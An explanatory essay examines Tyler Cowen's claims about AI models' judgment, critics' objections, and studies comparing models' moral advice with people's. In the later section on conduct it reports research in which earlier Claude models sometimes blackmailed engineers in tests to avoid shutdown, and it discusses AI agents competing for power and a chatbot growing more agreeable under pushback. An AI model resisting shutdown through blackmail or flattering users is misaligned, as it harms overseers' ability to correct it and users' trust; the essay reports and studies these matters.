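# Tyler Cowen on the ethical judgment of AI models

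## What Cowen has said about the models' judgment, and why

Tyler Cowen is an economist at George Mason University in Virginia. According to his website, he also chairs the Mercatus Center, a research institute there. He writes the blog Marginal Revolution with his colleague Alex Tabarrok and has written columns for Bloomberg and, more recently, for the online publication The Free Press.

Since early 2023 Cowen has also been a prominent enthusiast for large language models such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT. He has praised one model after another as a source of answers, and in February 2026 he said he would vote for Claude or GPT over most current leaders. He may think the models have better ethical judgment than most people, but no post, column or interview has been found in which he says so. The remark about voting is the clearest comparison he has made, and it concerns people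 in office. Most of his other praise concerns economics, knowledge or general intelligence.

### What "judgment" might mean

Ethical judgment covers several abilities, and a model can have some of them without the others. Suppose an office worker discovers that a colleague has been padding expense claims, and asks a model whether to report it.

The model's recommendation to her is *moral advice*. Researchers often score advice by asking readers how good it is. Knowledge at Wharton describes research by Terwiesch, Nave and Meincke on how much people trust ethical advice from an AI.

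*Moral reasoning* means recognising and weighing the considerations behind the advice, such as how much money is involved or the chance that someone else will take the blame.

*Moral conduct* is what a model does when it acts. If the company gave the model its accounts to process and the model came across the padded claims, it might flag them or let them through. It might let them through even if it had given good advice about them when asked.

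A claim that models do any of this "better" also needs a *human baseline*, meaning the people the models are compared with. Students, a newspaper's advice columnist and members of a legislature are very different baselines, and a model may do better than one and worse than another.

Cowen often uses the term *reasoning model*, which means a language model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Two such models, OpenAI's o1 and o3, drew some of his warmest praise.

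### Exams, economics and "AGI": 2023 to 2025

In *AI is improving faster than most humans realize*, Cowen (2023) warned Bloomberg's readers that many people were in for a shock. Part of his evidence was that ChatGPT had earned a D on an undergraduate labour economics exam set by his colleague Bryan Caplan, while a model from Anthropic, then still in testing, had passed a blind-graded graduate exam in law and economics. Cowen recommended the models for writing code and for tutoring, but thought them "not always reliable" and better as a source of ideas than as a check on facts. The article does not discuss ethics.

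When OpenAI launched o1 in September 2024, it put Cowen's endorsement on a promotional page, *Tyler Cowen* (2024). He said that, as far as he could tell, one could ask o1 "any economics question and it has a good answer", and called this "really quite significant". OpenAI chose the words and had a product to sell, so the page is weak evidence about the model. But it probably reflects Cowen's view, because he made much the same claim elsewhere, calling o1 "a very good economist" and inviting readers to stump it.

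A sceptical writer at Econlib, an economics website, took up the invitation but had no access to o1, so tested a smaller model, GPT-4o mini. The test question was designed to catch people who reason from a price change without asking what caused it. GPT-4o mini failed even after repeated hints. Commenters then gave the question to o1, which answered correctly.

That episode fits Cowen's own complaint that people judge AI by its weaker versions. In *o1 pro*, a February 2025 post on Marginal Revolution about a version of o1 that cost $200 a month, he advised discounting "rather severely" the criticisms of anyone who had not used it. He called o1 pro the "smartest publicly issued knowledge entity the human race has created", with an exception for Deep Research, another OpenAI product. He cited the physicist Adam Brown's view that the best answer to a question comes from one of a handful of world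 experts, and the second best from a leading AI model. Cowen agreed that rather few people alive could give him better answers to his questions.

Cowen was referring to economics exams and other "naturally occurring" tests of knowledge. He acknowledged that it was more debatable which model was the best creative writer or poet. He did not mention moral questions.

His broadest verdict came two months later, when OpenAI released o3. "I think it is AGI, seriously," he wrote in Marginal Revolution's *o3 and AGI, is April 16th AGI day?* (2025). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, has no agreed definition, but it roughly means a system that can match people across most intellectual work. Cowen did not define it, but suggested that readers put many questions to o3 and then ask themselves "just how much smarter was I expecting AGI to be?" He had little patience with benchmarks, and he doubted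 that AGI would be much of a social event, since people would take a long time to learn to use it properly.

In a follow-up, reproduced in New Savanna's *AGI, really?* (2025), Cowen went further and said that o3 "wipes the floor with the humans" on "a vast array of topics and methods". He added that it made mistakes and that simple questions could trick it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of such claims, rejected Cowen's verdict the next day in *OpenAI's o3 and Tyler Cowen's Misguided AGI Fantasy* (2025).

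Of Cowen's remarks from this period, this one is the most likely to cover ethics, because "a vast array of topics" might include anything. But he named no moral question that o3 had handled well, and the dispute was about whether o3 counted as AGI. His praise for its successor, o3-pro, was narrower still. According to *o3 Turns Pro*, a review of the model, Cowen was among those who found that it made things up far less often than o3 did.

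### Religion, bots and government: 2026

Cowen's writing came closer to moral subjects in 2026, and its tone became more mixed. In *Can AI Help Us Find God?*, a Free Press column he announced on Marginal Revolution in January, he wrote that current models know more about the Bible, the Quran and other religious texts than most human specialists do, and that they are "very good at answering questions". But he doubted that an AI could, for now, preach well enough to send a congregation out to help others. Cowen, who describes himself as secular, expected churches to respond by offering more of what only people can provide.

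His next Free Press column was about Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents post messages to one another. The excerpt in Marginal Revolution's *My Free Press column on Moltbook* (2026) is unflattering to the agents. Cowen cites measurements by Rohit Krishnan, an AI expert, who found that the agents kept returning to the same few subjects and that a small share of them did much of the talking. "Made in our own image, indeed," Cowen comments. He expected the bots to say virtually everything given enough time, including conspiracy talk, "highly unpleasant political views" and plans for love-ins. Posting is a mild form of conduct, and Cowen thought the agents resembled people in it, without suggesting they were any better.

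Cowen made the remark about voting in the same month, on the economist Russ Roberts's interview podcast, EconTalk (2026). They recorded the episode, *AI, Employment, and Education (with Tyler Cowen)*, on 24 February, and it came out on 30 March. They spent most of the hour on jobs and universities, and a few minutes near the start on government.

When Roberts asked whether AI would put people out of work, Cowen predicted, among other things, more government jobs for lawyers, because somebody would have to write many new laws for AI systems. He added that "a big part of me believes" AI systems would draft these laws better than people, though he did not expect anyone to let them, "rightly or wrongly". He stopped short of asserting this outright, and he was talking only about laws on AI.

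Roberts doubted that AI would be good at this sort of thing, since governing is mostly a matter of trade-offs. Cowen replied: "I would vote for [Claude] or GPT over most of our current leaders". He extended the preference to people in the regulatory apparatus. (The transcript has "CLAW" where the brackets are. It also renders Keynes as "Kane's" and Say's law as "sales law", and elsewhere in the conversation Roberts talks about Claude by name, so Claude is almost certainly what Cowen said.)

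He immediately added that this was "not how it's going to work" and that governments would use the models as an aid. His reason for the preference was that he thought a model gives "on average better governance answers". He said that the leading models did not exactly share his point of view, but that their answers were still better than "what we typically have in office".

Cowen was talking about Claude's *answers*, so his remark concerns the advice it gives. Nobody had asked how Claude would behave if it had to run a ministry and defend a budget. He said "on average" and "most", so he would presumably still prefer some leaders to Claude. He was also comparing Claude with people who hold power, and did not say whether he thinks they are wiser or more foolish than the public that elects them. We therefore can't infer from this remark how he would compare Claude with most people.

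He also did not expect AI to improve government overall. Within the same few minutes, he predicted that some governance would get worse in the short run, as "high quality, but pointless" AI-written comments overwhelm the agencies that invite the public's views on new rules. He said his biggest worry about AI and the economy was that AI would change governance in ways that are hard to predict, possibly for the worse. Even if AI gives better answers than a minister, it can still leave the ministry worse off if huge numbers of people use it to write to the ministry.

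Later in the hour, Roberts described students struggling together over great books, and doubted that AI could help anyone absorb "what we might call wisdom and common sense" in that way. Cowen proposed an experiment in which each student takes a single class with an AI, in a small group if the subject calls for one, to see whether they want more. If human warmth or depth is missing and matters, he said, students will not take the class. He answered as an economist, leaving the question of wisdom to students' choices rather than taking the opportunity to say that the models are wise.

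Cowen described his conversations with the models as "very formal, very scientific", and said he probably would not give them detailed information about anyone's personal life, because a company might go bankrupt or be hacked. Many people who want moral advice want it about their families, friends and jobs. His account suggests that he bases his high opinion of the models mainly on other kinds of questions.

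Cowen's posts from the autumn of 2026 add little on ethics. In Marginal Revolution's *Why I do not use LLMs more*, he praised the models' advice on matters of taste, writing that they are "so very, very good" at matching him to books and music that he keeps leaving them to enjoy what they recommend. Around the same time, someone asked him to write a blurb for Ethan Mollick's book *Coexistence* that would address AI readers, and he jokingly assured "my friendly AIs" that Mollick appreciates their "virtues". The joke is weak evidence of his views on the models' ethical judgment.

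### The argument behind the remarks

Cowen has not set out a case for trusting the models' judgment from start to finish. The parts lie scattered across the blog, the columns and the interview. Put together, they go roughly like this:

1. Compare the model with the people who would otherwise do the job, rather than with an ideal adviser. (Reconstructed. Cowen argues this way in particular cases but does not state it as a rule for judging advisers.)
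2. Models know far more than any person does. (Stated, though Cowen does not offer it as a reason for the remark about voting.)
3. On government, their answers are better on average than those of people in office, even though they differ from Cowen's own views. (Stated.)
4. The main obstacle is whether people will listen. (Stated.)

Cowen compares AI with actual people in small matters too. He runs Emergent Ventures, a grant programme, and interviews its applicants. When Roberts asked on EconTalk about using AI for those interviews, Cowen said it would soon be better than most human interviewers and perhaps already was. He was less sure about the very best interviewers, but said that "if it beats most", that is already progress. For Cowen, an adviser is worth having if it is better than the person who would otherwise give the advice, even if it is not excellent.

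He explains the method most fully in two posts from late 2026 about "disempowerment", the worry that people will lose control or agency as AI does more of their thinking. In *Avoiding disempowerment through protectionism?*, on Marginal Revolution, he imagines twenty important mathematical problems. In one world, AIs work on them with some human guidance. The AIs solve seventeen, humans solve one, and two stay open. In another world, a ban or limit on AI leaves the work to humans, who solve three over a longer period. The humans in the second world solve more problems themselves, but Cowen thinks they are more disempowered, because human effort as a whole, including the work of building AIs, accomplishes much less there. He compares their pride to that of an economist who finds his problem already solved in an unknown manuscript, ignores it, and takes the credit.

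In *Disempowerment vs. net disempowerment*, Cowen asked GPT whether anyone had properly weighed the power AI gives people against the power it takes away. GPT found surprisingly little. He concluded, as he had before, that the critics are "long on emotion and short on social science, marginal thinking, and comparative analysis". He also pointed out that if mental laziness is what will disempower people, growing wealth might have much the same effect more slowly. The relevant measure would then be the extra harm that AI adds.

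Neither post mentions elected officials, so applying the method to them is a reconstruction. By that method, a list of Claude's mistakes would be no argument against taking its advice on policy until someone had also listed the minister's mistakes. This is a good rule, and critics of AI often skip the second list. But Cowen skipped it too, at least on EconTalk, where he gave no example of a question that a model had answered better than a politician.

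In the late-2026 posts, Cowen also raised a reservation that bears on the voting remark. He quoted with approval GPT's view that the strongest counterargument is that the power AI gives people might be temporary and revocable, while their loss of power might be permanent. If so, the average quality of the models' answers is not the only thing that matters, because voters can remove a bad leader at the next election but might find it harder to take back a job they had given to a machine. Cowen does not apply the point to officeholders, and it is less pressing for now because he expects the models to serve only as aids.

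Cowen states the claim about knowledge most plainly in *AI is about to expose you*, a Free Press column that he excerpted on the blog: "Large language models know much, much more than we do." The column is about what people reveal about themselves by how they use AI. Cowen calls AI "a moral and intellectual mirror of sorts" in the sense that it shows the user's own morals and intellect. Some people turn out to be lazy and hand in work they have not checked. Others are curious and ask about the building in front of them. One man secretly recorded his dates so that an AI could suggest improvements to his banter, and Cowen thinks he already knows what is wrong with the man.

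Knowing more must help in answering questions about government. Someone who has read the history of rent control in forty cities starts with an advantage over someone who has read a briefing note. But much of governing is deciding whose losses to accept, and that depends less on how many facts an adviser knows. Cowen does not say how he gets from the models' knowledge to the quality of their answers about government. Most likely he doesn't infer one from the other, and simply reads the answers and finds them good.

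Cowen says the models don't quite share his views but are still better than the people in office, which suggests that he is responding to something besides agreement. This matters because his approval would be worth very little if the models only repeated his opinions. Flattery could still explain his approval, since chatbots tend to please their users. When Roberts called AI "awfully obsequious" in the discussion of AI interviewers, Cowen replied that users can change this very easily.

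Cowen has held for years that people don't make full use of AI models. When the host of Sana Labs' interview *Tyler Cowen* asked why AI was barely visible in economic statistics, he said, "We haven't figured out how to use the very best models." On EconTalk he said that when people write to him with a question, he sometimes tells them that GPT has a better answer than he does, and sends them that.

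None of these steps mentions ethics. To conclude that the models have better *ethical* judgment than most people, one would have to add that good answers about government depend on good moral reasoning, and that officeholders reason about morals at least as well as everyone else. Cowen has asserted neither. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* makes the claim directly, stating that today's systems are "probably more adept at moral reasoning than the median human". Researchers can test this claim because it specifies an ability and a baseline.

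## What the doubters object to

Cowen has made no general claim about the ethics of AI models, so it is reasonable that most of his critics have argued with him about other subjects. Russ Roberts came closest to discussing ethics, in a couple of sentences about government. Gary Marcus was writing about general intelligence, William Benzon about whether language models help anyone understand language, and Zvi Mowshowitz about AI systems far more powerful than today's. Their arguments need some adapting to apply to moral judgment.

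### Trade-offs

Roberts told Cowen on EconTalk that "you don't optimize governance," because it is "almost inherently about trade-offs" between things people care about. The objection is stronger if one adds that such questions have no right answer, though Roberts did not say so. Suppose a town can afford either a flood wall or a bus line. A model can estimate how many houses the wall would save and how many people would ride the bus. But if it then recommends the wall, it has ranked the homeowners' losses above the long walks of people without cars, and no further estimate will show that this ranking was correct.

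Cowen replied that the models' answers are better on average than those of people in office, but he did not say what makes an answer better. If he meant that the models strike the right balance between homeowners and bus riders, he assumed what Roberts had questioned. He may have meant only that the models catch officials' mistakes, such as putting the wall in the wrong place or forgetting that the bus depot floods too. An adviser that catches these gives better answers by anyone's standard. Cowen's reply works for such mistakes, which are probably common, but not for cases where competent people agree on the facts and still want different things.

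Cowen made his own claim harder to assess a few minutes later, when he explained why governance worried him. He said that we have worse models of politics than of economics and don't even know what the median voter wants on AI. How good a policy is depends partly on what politicians and voters will do with it. If we understand that so poorly, it is hard to tell which answers about government are better.

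Chatbots may also handle trade-offs less thoughtfully than they appear to. In Harvard's *Trusting AI with Ethical Questions?* (2026), David Kidd says some now-outdated chatbots rated tragic trade-offs as very difficult, then made the same choice in almost every trial.

Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, would give Roberts a bolder answer than Cowen did. Seb Krier, who writes about AI policy, expects people to stay in charge partly because many decisions are normative, meaning that they depend on what ought to happen, and so need human input. Mowshowitz replied in February 2026 that "the AIs will be better at normative decisions, too" and that there are "no inherently human inputs, only skill issues". If he is right, weighing homeowners against bus riders is a skill, and a model could become better at it than the mayor, though the bus riders might still want a vote.

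### Conscience and responsibility

Pope Leo XIV raises a similar concern in the encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, in a paragraph that Haggstrom quotes in *Pope Leo XIV is concerned about AI*. Leo warns that making AI more moral will not suffice if only a handful of people decide what counts as moral. He wants the ethical frameworks behind AI to be open to public discussion, because otherwise the people who control the systems will impose their own moral vision on everyone else.

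Cowen's two preferred candidates, Claude and GPT, come from two companies. If every town council consulted them about walls and buses, those companies would have some influence over thousands of councils. Each council might get better advice than its mayor could offer, but the country would have fewer independent opinions.

In *Michael Strain applauds Pope Leo XIV*, the economist Michael Strain approves of another passage of the encyclical, in which Leo says that AI systems have no moral conscience, since they "do not judge good and evil" or bear responsibility for consequences. Leo also says that they do not undergo experiences. On EconTalk, Roberts made a related point about the college he runs in Israel, where some students have read the Iliad after coming back from war. He said that reading it in conversation with a machine is not the same as reading it alongside people who have been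 through war too. Cowen more or less accepted this and returned to his suggestion of small groups.

Neither Leo nor Strain was answering Cowen. A model's lack of a conscience is also a weaker argument against taking its *advice* than it might seem, since doctors rely on medical textbooks, which have no conscience or experiences either.

The objection about responsibility is harder to dismiss. Cowen expects the models to serve only as aids, so the mayor would still have to answer for a flood wall that failed. That works as long as the mayor thinks about the advice before signing. But Cowen also complains that people don't listen to the models enough, and the more closely officials follow a model, the less their signatures show that they made the decision themselves.

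Some people would go much further than Cowen. Forethought, a research organisation, has published a case for handing important moral decisions to AIs that reflect philosophically, on the grounds that they are more likely than people to find the right answers and less likely to make horrendous errors. One objection is that this would disenfranchise humans. The reply is that the default course would disenfranchise far more beings, because society might deny digital minds any standing. That reply will persuade only people who already think digital minds could matter morally.

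### Unfamiliar cases

Marcus thinks Cowen mistakes fluent recombination of training text for intelligence. His April 2025 article responded to Cowen's verdict that o3 was AGI, and it does not discuss ethics. He calls language models "regurgitation-with-minor-changes machines". In his view, they do well when a question closely resembles many examples in their training text, but often fail when it differs subtly from those examples.

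His evidence came from the day of o3's release. Colin Fraser, a persistent sceptic, found that o3 correctly answered only about 87 percent of a set of addition problems that any calculator would get right. Transluce, a company that studies how models reason, posted many examples of o3 making things up and then defending them.

Later models have made the simple form of Marcus's explanation hard to believe. In February 2026 Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads an international report on AI safety, wrote that leading models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Olympiad sets new problems every year, so a model is unlikely to do well by making small changes to old answers. Models have improved a good deal since then. But Marcus was right that their abilities are uneven. Bengio wrote that they were still "jagged", in that the same model may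 solve a complex problem and fail at a seemingly simple one.

His point about subtle differences could carry over to ethics. In the earlier example, an office worker's colleague pads his expense claims. Models have probably seen hundreds of versions of this problem, and the usual advice is to raise it with a manager. But if she mentions in passing that the manager told everyone to pad their claims to make up for unpaid overtime, that advice becomes useless, and perhaps dangerous to her. A current model would very probably notice this, but nobody can say in advance which detail it will miss, and mistakes in moral advice are harder to spot than mistakes in arithmetic.

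This matters for Cowen because his good opinion of the models' answers on government seems to come from reading them. Marcus recalls that Cowen once posted a Francis Bacon quotation that ChatGPT had made up, then deleted it without public acknowledgement. A single fake quotation is weak evidence about Cowen's reading in general. Still, he could have checked the quotation against Bacon's works, and there is nothing similar to check moral advice against.

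Cowen conceded from the start that o3 made mistakes and that people could trick it. Marcus says Cowen has otherwise mostly replied by calling him "always wrong" without listing any errors. Mindplex's *AI Now Predicts Human Ethical Judgments Quite Well*, an opinion piece from May 2024, contains a better reply. Its author expected models to be worse than people at extending human ethics to wildly different scenarios, but added that people behave erratically in those scenarios too. Cowen could say the same, since he usually compares the models with actual people. A person facing a new situation may also fall back on the nearest familiar one.

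### Answers without explanations

Benzon objects to Cowen's monograph about the "marginal revolution", the nineteenth-century shift in economics towards analysing small changes in what people buy, sell or produce. In its last chapter, Cowen suggests that the intuitions economists drew from this approach are becoming less useful. He points out that the people who built language models mostly ignored linguists and philosophers, including their intuitions, and were wildly successful. He calls the result a new way of understanding language.

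William Benzon (2026), in *Tyler Cowen has thrown in the towel*, asked how a model can be a way of understanding language when nobody understands how the model works. He put this to the interactive AI version of the monograph, which suggested that the models are "more telescope than Newtonian mechanics". That is, they are instruments for studying language but do not explain it. Benzon noted that this was a much weaker claim than Cowen's. He concluded that Cowen seemed to have given up on understanding the world and to be waiting for the machines to take over, though he admitted this was "a bit of hype".

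The AI version then agreed with Benzon and said that Cowen seemed comfortable with substituting "performance for comprehension". That is the software's reading of the chapter and should not count as a concession by Cowen. The software had also become more agreeable each time Benzon pushed, so its agreement doesn't add much to his case.

One example in the exchange is a Google DeepMind system that plays chess at grandmaster level without searching through possible moves. Nobody has to understand why its moves are good, because it wins. Moral advice can't be checked that way. If a model tells the office worker to keep quiet about the expenses, no result will show her whether it was right, so she has to look at the reasons. Accepting good outputs without an explanation is therefore more reasonable in chess, or in predicting share prices, than in ethics.

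Cowen could reply that the models will give her reasons at whatever length she likes, and that many wise people can't fully explain their own moral intuitions. That seems right. She can judge the stated reasons for herself even if they don't describe how the model reached its answer. Kidd mentions chatbots that call a choice very difficult and then nearly always choose the same way, which suggests that the stated reasons sometimes don't describe how the model decided.

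### Will good judgment now mean good behaviour later?

Mowshowitz is an unusual critic of Cowen because he thinks highly of the models. In the same February 2026 newsletter, he mocked a New York Times editorial for treating judgment as uniquely human, and wrote that AI clearly has "better judgment and negotiating skills than the average human". He was writing about judgment in general, not ethics specifically. He disagrees with Cowen about what will happen when AI systems become far more capable than people.

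Mowshowitz explained why in early 2024, in extensive notes on Cowen's interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Cowen had predicted that self-interested AI agents would trade with each other, perhaps in their own currencies, and would account for a growing share of the economy. Economists, Cowen included, like to "solve for the equilibrium", or work out where a process ends up once everyone has adjusted to it. Mowshowitz complained that Cowen had not done so here, and asked, "How do we survive?" He argued that if agents compete for money and power, the ones best at getting them will end up with most of both, and these may not be the ones that treat people well.

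On this argument, it isn't enough for Claude to be good. In *An ethical AI could be too good for this world*, published in the Church Times, Brown (2026) similarly asked whether less intelligent programs with fewer scruples could outcompete an ethical AI.

Giving good ethical advice also doesn't guarantee good conduct. The Mindplex author thinks that people mostly know what is right but often ignore it when it conflicts with their interests. An AI system could likewise know everything people have written about ethics and still pursue some other goal. *How Anthropic aligns its models to be more ethically responsible* (2026), a blog post, relays a summary of research into earlier Claude models, which sometimes blackmailed engineers in tests to avoid being shut down. The standard training used chat conversations and did not cover tasks in which the model used tools to act. So a model could learn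 to give good answers in conversation without learning to behave well when carrying out tasks.

The same research also had a somewhat encouraging result. When Anthropic trained Claude on responses that included ethical deliberation, the rate of misbehaviour fell from 22 percent to 3 percent. Teaching moral reasoning improved moral conduct, so the two are evidently connected, at least in these models. The connection might not hold in a much more powerful system. Today a person usually decides whether to act on a model's advice. A system that could achieve its aims without anyone's agreement would face choices that no current model faces, and researchers can't observe those choices in advance.

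Mowshowitz notes that ordinary AI projects often fail at the first attempt and succeed later, but warns that with superintelligence "all you get is that first try". He accepts that the good behaviour of today's models would help if developers could use each trustworthy model to make the next one even more trustworthy. But he asks why anyone expects that to be easier than the original problem.

Cowen has been sceptical of such fears for years. *Tyler Cowen on the existential risk of AI* (2023) reproduces part of a December 2022 talk in which he described the worry that AI might "pulp us into paperclips". He then turned to the sociological question of how this worry had become linked to charitable work against malaria.

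By Mowshowitz's account, Cowen gave Patel a fuller argument. Cowen thought that more intelligence was more likely to reduce the risk of catastrophe than to increase it, and that without it civilisation might decline to something like the medieval Balkans. He also doubted that more intelligence would keep bringing gains, since the universe may not be "that legible". If so, future systems will differ less from present ones than Mowshowitz fears, and present behaviour will be a better guide to them. But this doubt is in tension with Cowen's more recent picture of AIs solving seventeen of twenty important mathematical problems. Cowen had some worries too, and wanted a group of nations to dominate AI to gain time. Mowshowitz found this hard to reconcile with Cowen's expectation that AI would change rather little.

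The economist Scott Sumner holds a version of the view that intelligence leads to ethical behavior, which Peter McCluskey examines in *Further thoughts on AI ethics* (2025). McCluskey expects advanced AIs to cooperate with one another but is less sure that they will include humans in that cooperation, since people have not treated chickens any better as they became more intelligent.

Others reach a hopeful conclusion without assuming that intelligence makes anyone good. One speaker in *Dialogue*, a conversation about whether AI systems would naturally learn the concept of goodness, used to take the game-playing program AlphaZero as strong evidence that a system can have strategic ability without moral ability. The speaker still thinks this is possible, but says that the most efficient way to build a capable system has turned out to involve teaching it nearly all human concepts, which makes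 it much easier to get good behaviour.

*How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues by analogy with image models. These models classify pictures in somewhat inhuman ways, and altered images that would fool no person can fool them, but they may still be reliable enough to use. If current language models behave well despite having strange motives, more powerful ones might too. Mowshowitz would probably answer that people can correct an image model after it makes a mistake but may not get the chance with a superintelligence.

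## How models compare with people on moral questions

Since 2023, researchers have tested language models on moral questions, sometimes with people for comparison. The studies below bear on the claim that models judge moral questions better than most people. They don't test Cowen's narrower remark that he would vote for Claude or GPT, because he had elected officials in mind and none of the studies included them.

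### Do people rate the advice higher?

Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), a team led from Georgia State University, ran an early comparison in *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*. The test is named after Alan Turing's idea of checking whether a judge can tell a computer from a person. The researchers asked 68 undergraduates on an introductory philosophy course to explain in a few sentences why each of ten acts was or was not wrong. In one, a man robs a passer-by at gunpoint to get money for drugs. The researchers picked the best student answer on each act and paired it with one from GPT-4. Then 286 American adults compared the pairs, without knowing that a computer had written half of the answers. The adults rated GPT-4's answers higher on almost every measure, including virtue and trustworthiness.

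When the researchers revealed that one answer in each pair came from a computer, the participants identified it more often than chance, possibly because it was the better answer. But the test mostly measured how well each side could explain an easy judgment, such as whether armed robbery is wrong, and students writing a few sentences for a study have little reason to polish them.

Danica Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-4o with a stronger competitor, the New York Times advice column The Ethicist. *Crocodile Tears*, by Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu, quotes their main result, that Americans rated GPT-4o's advice "slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful, and correct" than the column's. *Auditing the Ethical Logic of Generative AI Models*, by Neuman, Coleman and colleagues (2025), reports that GPT-4o also got higher ratings than a representative sample of Americans.

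Christian Terwiesch and two colleagues at the Wharton School had already run a blind test in 2023 comparing ChatGPT's advice with that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the same column. Penn Today's *Would you trust AI for ethical advice?*, published in July 2026, describes the test. Experienced professionals could not tell whether ChatGPT's advice was more or less useful than Appiah's, and other participants preferred ChatGPT's 59.6 percent of the time. In one of the researchers' newer studies on trust, people who at first resisted taking ethical advice from a chatbot became more willing as they saw how good its reasoning was.

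Terwiesch says the experiment put him off reading the column. Appiah, who wrote back to the researchers, said the AI got this result because it was persuasive and had found a "cultural average", and Terwiesch agrees. Their explanation is a serious objection to using ratings as a measure of moral quality, because most readers will find their own culture's average view agreeable whether or not it is right. A chatbot that gave readers in 1950 the average view of divorce would probably have been rated highly.

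The preferences are also weaker than they may sound. Here is an illustrative example with invented numbers. Suppose that readers score many answers from a model and many from people, that both sets of scores follow a normal distribution with the same spread, and that the model's average is 0.2 standard deviations higher. Now pick one answer of each kind at random. The difference between their scores also follows a normal distribution, with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, because the two variances add up. The model's answer wins whenever this difference is above zero, and the probability of that is

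Φ(0.2 / 1.41) ≈ 0.56,

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. So the model wins about 56 percent of the time, and the person wins the other 44 percent. On the same assumptions, a win rate of 59.6 percent, like ChatGPT's against Appiah, would correspond to an advantage of about a third of a standard deviation.

Readers may prefer a model's advice to Appiah's without preferring it to most people's, because they may not rate Appiah above most people, even though he is a distinguished philosopher. A columnist has to entertain and sometimes has to tell readers what they would rather not hear, so they might prefer their sister's advice to his too. Undergraduates on one course are also a poor stand-in for the public, since they are mostly young and have seen less of the situations that people ask for advice about.

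The representative sample of Americans is the most relevant baseline because it comes much closer to "most people". But as the example shows, a model can have a higher average rating even when a large minority of people are rated above it, and the ratings still measure what readers like.

### Is the reasoning good?

Readers may like an answer that overlooks something important, so some researchers have examined the reasoning itself. Seth Lazar, a philosopher at Johns Hopkins University, wrote the July 2026 essay for Cosmos Institute that ranks models above the median human. The ranking is his considered opinion, and he cites no measurement of the median human. He invites doubters to test one of the best models with their own dilemma. His lab, whose funders include OpenAI, has also run several experiments on parts of the question.

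In the first of these, in April 2025, people and models wrote moral analyses of twelve short cases, and judges who did not know which was which rated the models' analyses at least as highly as the people's. But when the researchers padded the cases with irrelevant detail, the models did worse relative to the people. The lab later ran a similar test with 1,000 cases and found that padding hardly affected which morally relevant features the models picked out. That partly answers Marcus's objection about unfamiliar cases, although irrelevant detail is easier to cope with than a change to a detail that matters.

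*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is a more detailed test. For it, 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote more than 23,000 criteria for judging answers to 1,000 dilemmas. In one dilemma, a mountaineering team has its last chance of the season to collect data for medical research, but its most reliable climber shows early signs of altitude sickness. An answer gains points for mentioning that this could be a warning about the other climbers, and loses points for recommending that the team leave the sick climber behind.

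The researchers tested 14 models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and graded mainly the reasoning the models wrote before answering. The models met roughly four fifths of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but fewer than half of those about weighing considerations against each other. Their scores were almost uncorrelated with their results in mathematics, coding or general knowledge. If that is right, Cowen's experience of asking models about economics is a poor guide to their ethics. But the smaller models in a family often scored higher than the larger ones. The researchers suspect this is because small models spell out more of their steps, so the benchmark may partly reward how much reasoning a model writes out.

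To check the scoring criteria, experts wrote arguments of about 500 words on 30 of the dilemmas. Even those they intended to be of high quality averaged only 0.53 to 0.55 out of 1. These figures aren't directly comparable with the models' percentages, but they show that a score well short of full marks isn't necessarily a poor one.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that without a human score on the same task, nobody can tell whether a model's score of 60 percent is better or worse than a person's would be. So they gave models the philosophers' task of listing what a good analysis of each case should contain. On 100 cases, the lists from Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 covered 84 to 89 percent of what the philosophers had listed. The same models had scored only about 70 percent when they wrote ordinary answers. Zhu and Lazar also judged that 44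 percent of the philosophers' criteria were too specific under the benchmark's rules. When they used AI models to rewrite those criteria, the average score for ordinary answers rose from 71 to 89 percent.

This is good evidence that models can recognise what matters in a written dilemma about as well as people trained in moral philosophy. It is also the best support for Lazar's claim about the median human, since people with that training are presumably better at this than most of us.

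Whether the models weigh the considerations equally well is less clear. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, captured 81 percent of the philosophers' points, almost as many as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zhu and Lazar take this to mean that even small models know a lot about morality. It could also mean the task is too easy to separate good reasoners from poor ones, since a long enough list will mention most of the right things. Zhu and Lazar accept that their method can't fully test whether a final recommendation follows from the considerations behind it. It would also help to know how much of one philosopher's list a second philosopher would capture. If the second philosopher captured 75 percent, the models' 89 percent would look very impressive.

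The study behind Kidd's remark about tragic trade-offs, by Hubbard and colleagues at Harvard's Allen Lab, is less flattering to the models. In April 2025 the researchers ran GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.2 fifteen times each. Every run included a "tragic" trade-off, in which each option sacrifices something people hold sacred. In one, a chief executive can afford to make a factory safer or to cut its pollution, but not both. The other is a choice between flood prevention and vocational training. The models rated these choices as much harder than choices between a moral value and a worldly one, such as safety and profit. Yet they chose factory safety or flood prevention in 52 of the 60 runs, whereas people had split about evenly in the earlier study that supplied the method.

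Hubbard and colleagues suspect that the models only appear to agonise, which is why the paper's title mentions crocodile tears. But fifteen runs of GPT-4o are more like one person answering the same question fifteen times, with no memory of it, than like fifteen people. Someone with settled views on safety would choose the same way each time, and might still find the choice painful. Uniform answers could therefore come from consistent views or from shallow deliberation.

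The agreement among four different models is more surprising. Similar training data might explain it, and Neuman and colleagues likewise found that seven models generally reached the same ethical decisions but varied in how well they explained them. But some of the agreement may come from a tendency to pick the first option. The Harvard study used only two tragic dilemmas, and the models favoured option 1 in both. In "routine" trade-offs, where no moral value is at stake, they also chose option 1 in 26 runs and option 2 in only 3, and stayed neutral in the rest.

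The difficulty ratings are stronger evidence that something was wrong. People find tragic choices harder than routine ones, such as choosing between higher pay and a shorter commute. Claude rated the routine choices at least as difficult as the tragic ones in 14 of its 15 runs. GPT-4o rated the tragic choices harder in 13 of its 15 runs, as people do, so not all the models had this fault. All four models are now outdated, and current models may answer differently.

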